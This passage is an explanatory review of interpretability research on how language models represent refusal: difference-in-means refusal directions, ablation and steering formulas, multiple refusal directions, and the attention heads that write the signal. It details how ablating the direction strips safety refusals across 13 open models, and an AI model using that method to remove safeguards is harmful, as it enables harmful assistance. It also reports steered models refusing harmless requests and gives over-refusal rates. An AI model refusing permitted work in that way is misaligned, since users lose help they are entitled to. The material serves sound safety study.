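The dot product r̂ · x measures how strongly the activation x expresses the direction r̂, and the formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x. The team ablated the direction at every token and every layer, after both the attention step and the MLP step. Ablating at a single layer would not have been enough, because later components could write the direction back into the residual stream.

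An invented model with only three numbers per activation makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the harmful requests average (4, 3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, −1, 1). Then:

- r = (4, 3, 1) − (1, −1, 1) = (3, 4, 0)
- length of r = √(3² + 4²) = 5
- r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The third number has the same average in both groups, so the vector's third entry is 0. A new activation, x = (2, 1, 5), has strength 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the direction. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5). The result has strength 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 along the direction, and its third number is still 5.

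Adding r to the same activation gives (5, 5, 5), whose strength of 7 overshoots the harmful average of 4.8. The result would have been 4.8 if x had started at the harmless average of −0.2. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a major limitation of steering by addition, which is that the method doesn't adjust for how much of the behaviour the model already shows. Adding the same vector can therefore have different effects on different prompts. The April post avoided the problem by setting the strength to the harmful average regardless of its starting value, which changes (2, 1, 5) to (3.68, 3.24, 5) in the example.

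Ablation also sets the strength to zero, whatever its starting value. This usually disturbs harmless activations less than subtracting r does. Subtraction would move the average harmless activation from −0.2 to −5.2, far from both groups, and any odd behaviour afterwards might come from that displacement, whereas ablation would move it only to zero. This advantage depends on zero being a normal value for harmless requests. If their average strength were 3, setting it to zero would also be a large disturbance.

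### Results across 13 models

Arditi and colleagues repeated the procedure separately for 13 open chat models from five families, so each model had its own vector.

| Family | Billions of parameters | How developers trained the models for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning on examples |
| Yi | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning on examples |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | Preference training |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | Preference training |
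| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | Preference training |

The necessity test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories, from fraud to physical harm. The models refused nearly all of them without intervention, but refusal rates dropped sharply in every model when the direction was ablated. The team counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, a method that doesn't distinguish compliance from gibberish. Their second measure, Llama Guard 2, rated many more replies as unsafe after ablation, which would be unlikely if they were gibberish.

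To test whether the vector was sufficient to cause refusal, they added it while the models processed 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse them. In the April post's examples from Gemma 7B, the steered model declined to list five books on machine learning on the grounds that this "would be unethical and potentially harmful". When asked why gamification matters in education, it responded that gamification is addictive and has no place in teaching.

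The researchers called it unsurprising that adding the direction caused refusals, because *Representation Engineering* had already induced some extra refusals this way. The new result was that ablating the direction stopped refusals, which overwriting the six heads in Llama 2 7B had failed to do.

The result holds across 13 models, which is strong evidence that it does not depend on one architecture or one developer's training. The range of prompts is narrower. The harmless test requests came from the same collection as the harmless training requests, and few everyday instructions are close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. The sufficiency test therefore provides little evidence about harmless requests that sound alarming.

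### Checking that ablation removed only refusal

To check whether removing the direction had damaged the models more generally, the team ran standard tests of ability on the altered models, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). For the largest model in each family, no score on these three tests changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues report that the scores stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original performance for all 13 models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

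TruthfulQA consists of questions that people, and models trained on their writing, are prone to answer with popular falsehoods. Accuracy on it fell in the largest model of every family, by between 1.0 percentage points in Llama 2 70B and 3.5 in Yi 34B, which went from 55.4% to 51.9%. These drops are small but consistent, whereas the changes on the other tests were a mixture of gains and losses.

The team attributes the TruthfulQA scores to the many questions that come close to topics models refuse, since the benchmark's categories include conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. A model that has lost its tendency to refuse might also accept false premises more readily. The direction could also carry something broader than refusal, such as a general wariness about dubious claims. The scores fit both explanations, and in either case the ablation affected more than the model's willingness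 to carry out harmful requests.

Adding a refusal vector can also make a model less accurate. When Panickssery and colleagues added theirs to Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU questions fell from 0.63 to 0.59. Subtracting it raised the average to 0.64. Their vector came from a different kind of prompt, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they illustrate why the results of testing ablation may not hold for addition.

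### Why a causal claim needs both interventions

A direction can classify text accurately but have little effect on what the model writes. *Representation Engineering* found this when it tested directions for a concept other than refusal, how pleasant a described situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier, had the highest accuracy, but strengthening or suppressing it barely changed the model's output. A direction from another method classified well and did steer the text, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The difference between class means performed best overall across the three tests of classification, steering and removal.

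A vector that passes only the addition test might cause refusals through a mechanism that the model never uses on real harmful requests, in which case it would not explain why the model ordinarily refuses. Many different changes to an activation could cause a refusal if a researcher makes them large enough.

A vector that passes only the ablation test may not be a signal to refuse. Removing it might stop refusals because this damages something the model needs in order to refuse, such as information about the topic of the request. Adding the vector to a harmless request, such as one for a book list, would then change what the model took the topic to be, or do nothing, and there would be no reason to expect a refusal.

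When the same vector passes both tests and the model keeps its other abilities, most of these alternatives become much less likely. The remaining explanation is that the direction's strength controls whether the model refuses, at least on requests like those in the tests. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction "mediates" refusal, meaning that the effect of a harmful request on the reply passes through it.

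The addition test is weaker than one Zou and colleagues describe, which they compare to rescue experiments in genetics. In their test, researchers remove the concept from the model completely, then put back only the candidate signal and see whether the behaviour returns. In the refusal experiment, the team added the vector to an intact model, so other signals that normally support refusal could still contribute. The result shows that the vector is sufficient in that setting, but not that it is the whole mechanism.

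Comparisons with arbitrary vectors also help. In an experiment on memorised quotations, *Representation Engineering* tested vectors whose components had been randomly shuffled. The model still completed more than 85% of famous quotations exactly, compared with 89.3% without intervention. Subtracting the real vectors cut this to 47.6% and 37.9%, so the particular direction mattered, not just the size of the change. In the refusal study, the check on harmless predictions partly serves the same purpose by excluding directions whose removal disturbs the model in general.

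Passing both tests doesn't show that the direction is the only one. A second vector at a different angle might pass them too, and later studies report several directions that affect refusal. The April post gave another argument for a single dimension. In the middle and late layers of Gemma 7B, the first principal component alone separated harmful from harmless activations, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because when two groups of prompts are very different, the largest variation will often be between the groups, even if several smaller differences determine what the model does.

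### What the direction might represent

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing the vector and does not establish what the vector represents inside the model. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not represent anything that has a simple name.

Removing the direction would have the same effect whether it means "this request is dangerous" or "decline this request", and so would adding it. If it means the request is dangerous, removing it would leave the model with no reason to refuse, and adding it would make a request for a book list appear dangerous. Gemma 7B's steered replies would fit this reading, since they call machine learning and gamification harmful. But models learn to give such reasons when they refuse, so a signal that only means "decline" might produce the same replies.

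The prompts can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal, because the two vary together in them. The model would refuse nearly every harmful request in the data and answer nearly every harmless one, partly because the team filtered out the exceptions. A difference in means includes every average difference between the two groups. In the three-number example, the first number might represent harm and the second a tendency to refuse. The vector (3, 4, 0) would then combine the two, and ablating it from (2, 1, 5) would reduce both, from 2 to 0.8 and from 1 to −0.6. Refusals would stop, but the experimenter could not tell which reduction had stopped them.

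The multiple-choice vector of Panickssery and colleagues avoids this confusion because the same question appears on both sides of the comparison. When they measured how closely each token of a Llama 2 reply matched the vector, "I cannot help" scored positive and "hack into your friend's Instagram account" scored negative. A vector for danger should have scored the second phrase positive, so theirs seems closer to refusal. Yet it barely affected written replies, while the vector that mixes harm with refusal had a large effect. The two teams also used different token positions, layers and steering strengths, which may explain some of that difference. A better test would use requests where harm and refusal don't coincide, such as harmless requests that the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues have since used such cases to argue that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

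### Limits that the researchers state

Arditi and colleagues present their result as an existence proof that each model they tested has a direction with these effects. They describe their procedure for selecting the direction as likely not optimal and dependent on several rules of thumb. A cleaner direction might have fewer side effects, for instance on TruthfulQA.

The researchers also warn that the finding may not apply to other models, particularly larger or proprietary ones. All 13 models they studied had been released by April 2024, and none writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers are also not confident that they measured side effects fully. They consider every available measure of a chat model's coherence flawed in some way, so they used several.

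According to the April post, the interventions show that changing the direction changes the reply, but they leave a larger gap. They do not explain how the model computes the direction from the words of a harmful request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal.

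## Tests of whether refusal has more than one direction

The phrase "a single direction" can stand for three claims. The narrowest is that one direction can control refusal, because removing it stops refusals and adding it causes them. A stronger claim is that only one direction can do this. The broadest is that a model represents all its refusals in the same way, whether the request is dangerous, unanswerable or incomplete. Arditi and colleagues tested only the narrowest claim, using harmful requests and everyday instructions.

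A model in which no direction passes both tests would show that one direction can't always control refusal. To show that more than one direction can control refusal, a researcher has to find a second direction that passes both tests and rule out that it works by changing the first. If removing a direction stops some refusals but not others, the model does not represent all refusals alike.

### Where the scale starts

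Directional ablation relies on zero being a normal strength for harmless requests. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, from the research group EleutherAI, argues that it often isn't, because activations tend to lie far from zero. A linear measure of strength is zero when the activation itself is zero, whereas an affine measure adds a constant, which puts the zero point somewhere else. The EleutherAI team put it at the average harmless activation, ν. With r as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and r̂ as the same vector at length 1, their edit is:

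x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + (r̂ · ν) r̂ + αr

The first subtraction is ordinary ablation. The next term restores the average strength for harmless requests, and the last moves the activation towards the harmful average by an amount set by α. The result has the average harmless strength when α is 0 and the average harmful strength when α is 1, whatever the activation's strength was before.

In the earlier three-number example, harmless requests had an average strength of −0.2 and harmful ones 4.8. The activation (2, 1, 5) becomes (0.68, −0.76, 5) when α is 0. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6, 5), which is almost the same because −0.2 is close to zero. If the averages were 30 and 35, ablation would shift a typical harmless activation by 30, six times the difference between the two averages.

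The team found this kind of problem in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention heads to read earlier tokens. Ablating its refusal direction made it produce strings of numbers and word fragments. Ablation changed the model's activations much more drastically than it changed Llama 2's. With the corrected zero point, the model wrote coherent text and stopped refusing, which showed that the earlier failure came from the formula for removing the direction, not from using a single direction.

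The team tested the method on ten open models, editing every token at one layer near the middle. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts were much closer at each setting of α than with plain addition. But the model came closest to refusing everything or nothing at α values of 1.5 and −0.5, outside the intended range, and in some other models no steering method fully controlled refusal. The team suggests that the vectors may be flawed or that ablation leaves behind some information about refusal, though a more sophisticated method of erasing information did not help. Other refusal directions could also explain the incomplete control, but the experiment did not look for any.

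### Searching for directions with gradients

A difference in means gives one vector for each layer and token position. It can't reveal whether other vectors would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for vectors by their effects instead. They left the model's weights fixed, started from a random vector, and used gradients to adjust it step by step so as to reduce three errors:

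- Adding the vector on harmless requests should make the model refuse.
- Ablating it on harmful requests should make the model answer.
- Ablating it on harmless requests should leave the model's predictions unchanged.

The team ran the search on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The resulting vectors caused refusals more reliably than difference-in-means vectors did, and stopped them about as well.

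The searched vectors also had fewer side effects than the difference in means. In Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 70.8% without intervention, 63.3% after ablating the difference in means and 67.9% after ablating the searched vector. Across seven models, the searched vectors reduced the loss of accuracy by 40% on average. Arditi and colleagues had suggested that TruthfulQA scores fell because many of its questions are close to topics that models refuse. At least part of the loss seems to have come from other information in the difference in means, since a different vector can stop refusals with less damage.

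Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. In two dimensions, such a region is a wedge between two perpendicular vectors b₁ and b₂. It contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ ≥ 0 and λ₂ ≥ 0

except zero. With more vectors the wedge becomes a cone, and the team calls it a concept cone because every direction in it should control the same concept. The coefficients can't be negative because adding −b₁ would push the model away from refusing. During the search, the team computed the three errors for random directions inside the cone as well as for the vectors at its edges, which tend to fail first.

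They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. This decline was faster in small models than in large ones, and in Gemma 2 2B it was marked after four dimensions. Larger models may have more room for separate directions, since each activation has 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Five is the number of dimensions in the largest cone reported, not a count of separate mechanisms.

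The cones are still hard to reconcile with the claim that only one direction can control refusal. A vector at a small angle to the refusal direction would pass both tests because the two overlap, but the vectors at the edges of a cone are perpendicular to each other. It is less clear whether these vectors control refusal separately.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Ablating one of two perpendicular directions does not change the activation's component along the other. This holds only at the layer where the ablation happens, because later layers compute new values from the altered activation.

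Ablating a direction perpendicular to the usual refusal direction can still reduce the strength along the refusal direction in later layers. In an invented model whose activations have two numbers, let r = (0, 1) be the refusal direction and u = (1, 0) the perpendicular one. Ablating u turns the activation (2, 3) into (0, 3), so the strength along r is still 3. Suppose the next layer has a neuron that fires in proportion to the strength along u and writes along r. In a normal run it adds 2, which raises the strength along r to 5. After the ablation it adds nothing, and the strength stays at 3.

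Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They searched for a vector that was perpendicular to the difference in means and still controlled refusal. They then ablated each vector in turn and measured the cosine similarity between the other vector and the model's activations on 128 harmful requests. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Ablating either vector reduced the activations' similarity to the other in later layers. A perpendicular vector may therefore stop refusals partly by weakening the original direction, in which case it is not a separate mechanism.

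The team therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They added this requirement to the search as a fourth error to minimise, and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Ablating any of these stopped more refusals than ablating a random vector, although the effect shrank with each further direction they found. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together stopped more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain, which suggests that they are versions of the same signal.

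This is the strongest evidence that more than one direction can control refusal. It contradicts the claim that there is only one such direction, but not the original finding that one can be enough to control refusal.

However, the independence is incomplete. The team measured it at the last token of harmful prompts, so the directions could still influence each other at other tokens or in ways that cosine similarity doesn't capture. The search also took its target replies from a model steered with the difference in means, and the researchers acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

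Gradient search can also find directions that a model rarely uses. The team optimised extra text to weaken one of the independent directions and succeeded, which shows that input text can affect it. However, such text is very unlike an ordinary request. It is still unknown how much each independent direction contributes to everyday refusals.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In most of the data researchers use to find a refusal direction, the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by comparing activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template.

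Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings differ for harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The correlation between an activation's position in one set of clusters and its position in the other was not always strong.

Neither a correlation nor simple steering can show that the model uses the two signals differently. Adding the harmfulness direction made models refuse, as adding the refusal direction does, but this would be expected if a model refuses because it recognises harm. To separate the signals, an experimenter needs a task in which recognising harm and declining lead to different replies. For example, if the model is asked "Is this request harmful?", a stronger impression of harm should push it towards "yes",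 while a stronger tendency to decline should push it towards "no".

Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion task" to create such a contrast. Steering along the harmfulness direction and steering along the refusal direction had opposite effects on the model's replies. If both vectors were noisy estimates of the same signal, they should have pushed the replies the same way. The opposite effects are also hard to explain by the vectors having come from different tokens.

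This result refines the single-direction account by splitting the route from request to refusal into at least two stages. A direction for the later stage could still control whether the model refuses. The harmfulness direction can also cause refusals, but it may do so by activating the later refusal signal. The result also fits a finding in *Representation Engineering*, where Vicuna 13B answered many requests that a classifier still identified as harmful from the model's activations.

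### Eleven categories of refusal

Refusals unrelated to harm are a more direct test of whether all refusals are alike. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six cover safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests the model can't properly fulfil because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities it lacks, or treat it as a person. The eleventh uses XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. For each category, the team computed a difference in means from 32 requests the model should decline and 32 it should answer.

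The directions varied widely in how similar they were to each other. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes was 0.92, while that between the directions for general safety and incomplete requests was 0.13. The lowest value for any pair was −0.06, between the over-refusal category and incomplete requests. The directions fell into two broad groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't fulfil.

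Sampling error doesn't explain these gaps. When the team drew new samples of 32 requests from the same category, the resulting directions had an average similarity of at least 0.97, although the smallest pools held only about 50 requests, so the samples overlapped. Topic probably isn't the whole explanation either, because every category covered many subjects.

To test whether the directions have different effects, Joad and colleagues steered the models on 200 prompts, half of which should be declined and half of which were harmless. The unsteered model refused 50% of each group. At the main steering strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should decline and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. They conclude that the directions act as a single control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

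That conclusion depends heavily on the strength. When a model refuses almost everything, the directions can't be compared on how selectively they increase refusal. At 30% of the main strength, five of the safety directions each made Gemma refuse 98% or 99% of the requests it should decline, but their over-refusal rates ranged from 56% to 82%. According to the appendix, the results differ at moderate strength and become nearly identical at high strength. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates close to 50% even at the main strength. The directions all tend to increase refusal, but there is only weak evidence that they are equally selective.

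The directions also changed the reasons that the models gave for refusing. When the team asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse, saying that it is an AI and can't steal. The direction for incomplete requests made it say it didn't understand. A judge model sorted refusals of 25 harmful prompts per direction, and for several directions in Gemma all 25 gave the same type of reason. The pattern was less clear in the other models. In Llama and Qwen, the direction for treating the model as a person led most often to safety explanations.

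The researchers then rewrote the prompts used to derive some of the directions, keeping the topics but inviting a different type of refusal. One rewrite raised the number of refusals that cited the model's abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three others raised the number that gave the intended reason by only 4 to 7 out of 50, and two did not raise it. The team infers that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The results support the claim that the directions influence the reason, but "mainly" seems too strong.

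### What survives ablation

Removing a direction is a better test of whether different refusals share a mechanism. Joad and colleagues ablated one safety-derived direction in Gemma, then tested the model on 47 requests per category, all of which it had originally refused. It still refused between 0% and 15% of the safety and content-policy requests, compared with 34% to 45% in the four categories of requests that it can't fulfil.

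The direction was involved in more than half of the refusals that had nothing to do with safety, but many others did not depend on it. This contradicts the claim that all refusals are alike, but not the result of Arditi and colleagues, who tested only harmful requests. Some of the replies that did not depend on the direction may also count as refusals only under a broad definition. A model that asks for details missing from a request has little in common with one that declines to describe a weapon.

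The separate directions for each category were much less informative. In Gemma, ablating them one at a time stopped between 0% and 14.1% of 227 refusals drawn from all the categories. Ablating the direction for incomplete requests stopped none. Since this apparently had no effect even on refusals of incomplete requests, its lack of effect on other refusals doesn't show that they use a different mechanism.

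The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the category. Two sets of 32 harmful prompts, chosen in different ways from the dataset WildGuardMix, gave directions that stopped 1.8% and 75.8% of the refusals in Gemma. Directions built from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 45.8% on average over five samples. The paper's main text reports 81.1% for the mixed direction, but its appendix gives that figure for a different selection of prompts. The mixed result still suggests that the categories share a component, though a less dependable one than the main text implies.

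The category based on XSTest contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, so its direction may reflect harm more than mistaken refusal. In a separate check of real over-refusals, the team subtracted the average activation for harmless requests the model answered from the average for harmless requests it refused. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.1 to the usual one, which compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones.

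If the usual direction represented refusal in general, both contrasts should contain it and the similarity should be higher. The low value suggests that much of the usual direction represents harm, even though the team measured it at a template token, where Zhao and colleagues found clusters based on refusal. The value could also be low because over-refusals come from small shifts that vary by task, as Maskey and colleagues proposed. Both explanations may be partly right.

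### Shared and specialised latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for components shared by the 11 directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 latents were shared by all 11 categories.

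They describe a shared core of latents and a tail of latents for particular reasons or topics. The core included latents they labelled as requests for harmful content and as questions that treat the model as a person. The tail included latents for harassment and for transcribing audio. Adding the average vector of just ten high-ranking latents also raised both refusal and over-refusal, while adding randomly chosen latents had much weaker and less regular effects.

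The overlap may exaggerate how much the categories share. Most categories used the same harmless prompts for comparison, and a list of 1,000 could include many latents that barely distinguish refused from answered requests. The labels are also uncertain. A language model wrote them from the prompts that activated each latent most, and it labelled the same latent "Commissioned public-harm communications" in one dataset and "Unsupported modality request" in another. The latent may respond to something both kinds of request share, or the labels may describe the datasets better than they describe the latent.

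### Lack of knowledge and safety

A more tightly controlled comparison covers just two reasons to refuse. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four prompts with similar wording. One set asks for the phone number of:

- a character in an invented novel, which the model can't know
- a named resident of the user's building, which would invade that person's privacy
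- the Library of Congress, an answerable counterpart to the first request
- the building's management office, a harmless counterpart to the second

The team used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets of prompts for which all six models refused the two problematic prompts and answered the other two. This selection makes the comparison clear but leaves out borderline cases.

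The researchers computed one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals, each time subtracting the average activation for the matching control prompts from the average for the refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models. Shared wording can't explain this similarity, because the subtraction removes what a refused prompt has in common with its control. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, gave similar results.

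The team also calculated how much of each direction lies along the line midway between them, and obtained values of 0.92 to 0.95. These values follow directly from the cosine similarity between the two directions, so they are not further evidence of a large common component. If the cosine is c, the value must be √((1 + c)/2), and even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71. The similarity itself, 0.70 to 0.79, indicates that the directions overlap substantially but clearly differ.

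In the same Gemma model, Joad and colleagues found similarities of 0.30 and 0.69 between their two general safety categories and requests for unsupported abilities. Son and colleagues found a higher value of 0.71 in that model. They matched their prompts more closely and chose the layer with the best agreement, either of which may account for the higher value. The two studies also define refusals for lack of ability or knowledge differently.

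The overlap was asymmetrical. A simple classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals and their controls. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues take this to mean that safety refusals rely more on the common component. The knowledge classifier could also have learned to recognise invented names, which wouldn't help it with safety refusals. Its accuracy of about 95% on knowledge prompts also fits this explanation.

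The team proposes that the model selects refusal first and the reason for it later. Shifts along a direction specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most layers and separated only at the end. In the final layer, the common component favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either direction to harmless control prompts increased both kinds of refusal, strongly in the further-trained Llama, moderately in Qwen and weakly in Gemma.

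The evidence for a common signal is stronger than the evidence for that order of events. The asymmetry between the classifiers was already present in early layers, so information that distinguishes the two kinds of refusal is available well before the final layers. The late separation may reflect how the model words its explanation, after the reason has already affected whether it refuses. In either case, one direction can influence both kinds of refusal even though the model represents them differently.

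Son and colleagues also looked for attention heads that contribute to the common direction, choosing the five in each further-trained model whose outputs aligned with it most. Removing these heads reduced the activations' strength along the direction more than removing random heads did, and patching them into control prompts raised it more than patching in random heads did. The heads were mostly in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but spread over early and middle layers in Gemma. Ten heads chosen for the knowledge-specific direction had a similar effect on that direction, although removing them in Gemma unexpectedly increased its strength on safety prompts.

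The team selected the heads because they write along a direction, so it is unsurprising that the direction weakened without them. The comparison with random heads confirms that the selection worked, but the team measured the strength of an activation and did not report whether the models stopped refusing. They state that the heads do not establish a complete causal circuit.

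## Tracing which components write and read the refusal signal

Son and colleagues chose their attention heads by measuring what each one adds along a known direction. The first patching studies had no such direction, so researchers could only look for a change in the first word of the reply. With a refusal direction, researchers can measure a signal in the middle layers, then search separately for the components that write it and the later components that respond to it.

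### Scoring a component by its output

Because the residual stream is a running total, its strength along the unit vector r̂ is also a sum, with one term for each component:

r̂ · x = r̂ · embedding + Σ r̂ · (head output) + Σ r̂ · (MLP output)

Direct feature attribution measures how much each component writes along the refusal direction. If that direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), a head that writes (1, 2, 0) contributes 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A head that writes (4, −3, 7) contributes 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, although its output is much larger. This method scores every component from one run of the model, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each.

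A score from harmful requests alone can mislead. If the first head also writes (1, 2, 0) on harmless requests, it adds 2.2 in both cases and can't explain why the model treats them differently. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, therefore compare each component's average output on the two kinds of request. If r is the difference in means for the whole residual stream and r_c is the difference for component c, then:

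share of c = (r_c · r) / |r|²

The team scored whole attention and MLP layers, not individual attention heads, in Gemma 2 2B, Phi 4 mini, Qwen3 4B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. Attention layers had the largest individual shares. MLP layers generally wrote along the direction too, but to a similar degree on harmless requests. Attention layers distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better.

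*From Detection to Refusal* uses a similar score to find what it calls refusal heads and safety neurons in six models. It takes its direction from the difference between the model's average activations when writing a refusal and when writing a helpful answer. But it scores each head and neuron only on the refusals, so some of the safety neurons could be neurons that write along the direction whatever the request.

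### Why a high score doesn't prove a causal role

A component may write strongly along the direction without affecting the reply, because a later component cancels its contribution or because other components already supply enough of the signal. The method is also partly circular. Researchers compute the direction from the same outputs they then score, so some component will score highly even if the direction has no effect on behaviour.

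The opposite error, missing a component that matters, is just as likely. Suppose an early head writes (0, 0, 3), which adds nothing along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a later neuron responds to the third number by writing (3, 4, 0), it adds 5 along that direction. Attribution assigns the whole effect to the neuron, even though the neuron would have written nothing without the head.

A component with a negative share can still support refusal. Siu and colleagues found that MLP layers 12 and 14 in Qwen3 4B had negative shares. When they ablated the direction from the outputs of a chosen set of components, leaving either layer out of the set made the intervention less effective by around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because these layers add to the signal on harmful requests but add even more on harmless ones. A layer that adds 2 on harmful requests and 3 on harmless ones would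 have a negative share, but erasing its contribution would still remove 2 from the signal on a harmful request.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head's computation has two parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) sets how much weight the current token gives to each token it can draw on. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what the head copies from those tokens and writes to the residual stream. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, write the two parts as follows, leaving out normalisation:

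- weight: Aᵢⱼ = softmax(xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ)
- output at token i: Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

A head can read one feature and write another. Suppose a head's OV circuit reads the third number in a token's vector, doubles it and writes the result along (0.6, 0.8, 0). If that number is 3 and the QK circuit gives the token a weight of 0.5, the head adds 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 along that direction. If the weight drops to 0.1, the contribution drops to 0.6, even though the OV circuit hasn't changed.

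Because the OV circuit is linear, researchers can also run the calculation backwards:

r̂ · (W_OV x) = (W_OVᵀ r̂) · x

The right-hand side shows which direction in the token's activation makes the head write along r̂. For the invented head, this is (0, 0, 2), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction. If the third number represented harm, the head would be turning a harm signal into a refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that the two signals are separate implies that some components do this, alone or together.

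### From detecting harm to refusing

*From Detection to Refusal* looks for a path between detection heads and refusal heads, two groups of attention heads. To find detection heads, the researchers wrote pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as "bomb" or "model". A head scores highly if, at the last token of the input, it attends much more to that word when the word is harmful. The researchers chose refusal heads by their output, taking those that write most strongly along the refusal direction during the reply.

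The team first set the output of the detection heads to zero. The refusal heads then wrote less along the refusal direction, and the drop grew as the team removed more detection heads. Removing randomly chosen heads had little effect, while removing safety neurons had a larger effect than removing detection heads. But zero may be an unusual output for a head, so it may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to harm.

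The researchers also wanted to exclude a shared cause. An earlier component might drive both groups of heads, so that both become active on harmful requests even though neither affects the other. They swapped the detection heads' outputs between the paired requests and measured the refusal heads' contribution in four conditions:

1. the harmful request, unchanged
2. the harmful request, with detection outputs from the neutral request
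3. the neutral request, unchanged
4. the neutral request, with detection outputs from the harmful request

The table gives the proportion of the difference between the first and third conditions that each swap accounted for.

| Model | Neutral outputs in harmful request | Harmful outputs in neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
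| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

A shared cause can't explain the two-way effects in the first five models. Everything before the detection heads stayed the same, so if an earlier component were driving both groups independently, changing the detection heads would not have affected the refusal heads.

The effect may still pass through other components, including the safety neurons. It also leaves much of the gap unexplained. When the detection heads' outputs were replaced with neutral ones, the refusal heads in those five models kept about 65% to 80% of the extra contribution that a harmful request produces. In every model, inserting the harmful outputs had a larger effect than removing them, as expected if several routes lead to the refusal heads. The six heads that Arditi and Obeso found in Llama 2 in 2023 behaved similarly, in that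 they could start a refusal, but the model could also refuse without them.

Llama 3 8B is the exception. The researchers suggest that its path is more diffuse or partly bypasses the detection heads. Its refusal heads also differed less between harmful and neutral requests to begin with, so there was a smaller difference to explain.

These measurements stop at the refusal heads' output. To test the effect on replies, the team strengthened the components and ran the models on prompts designed to get round refusals. The share of replies that Llama Guard rated safe rose in all six models, for example from 53% to 87% in Llama 2 7B. Refusals of borderline harmless prompts also rose in five of them, most sharply in Mistral 7B, from 31.6% to 48.3%. The components can clearly influence replies when amplified, but this test doesn't measure how much an ordinary refusal depends on them.

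### A gate that writes little to the output

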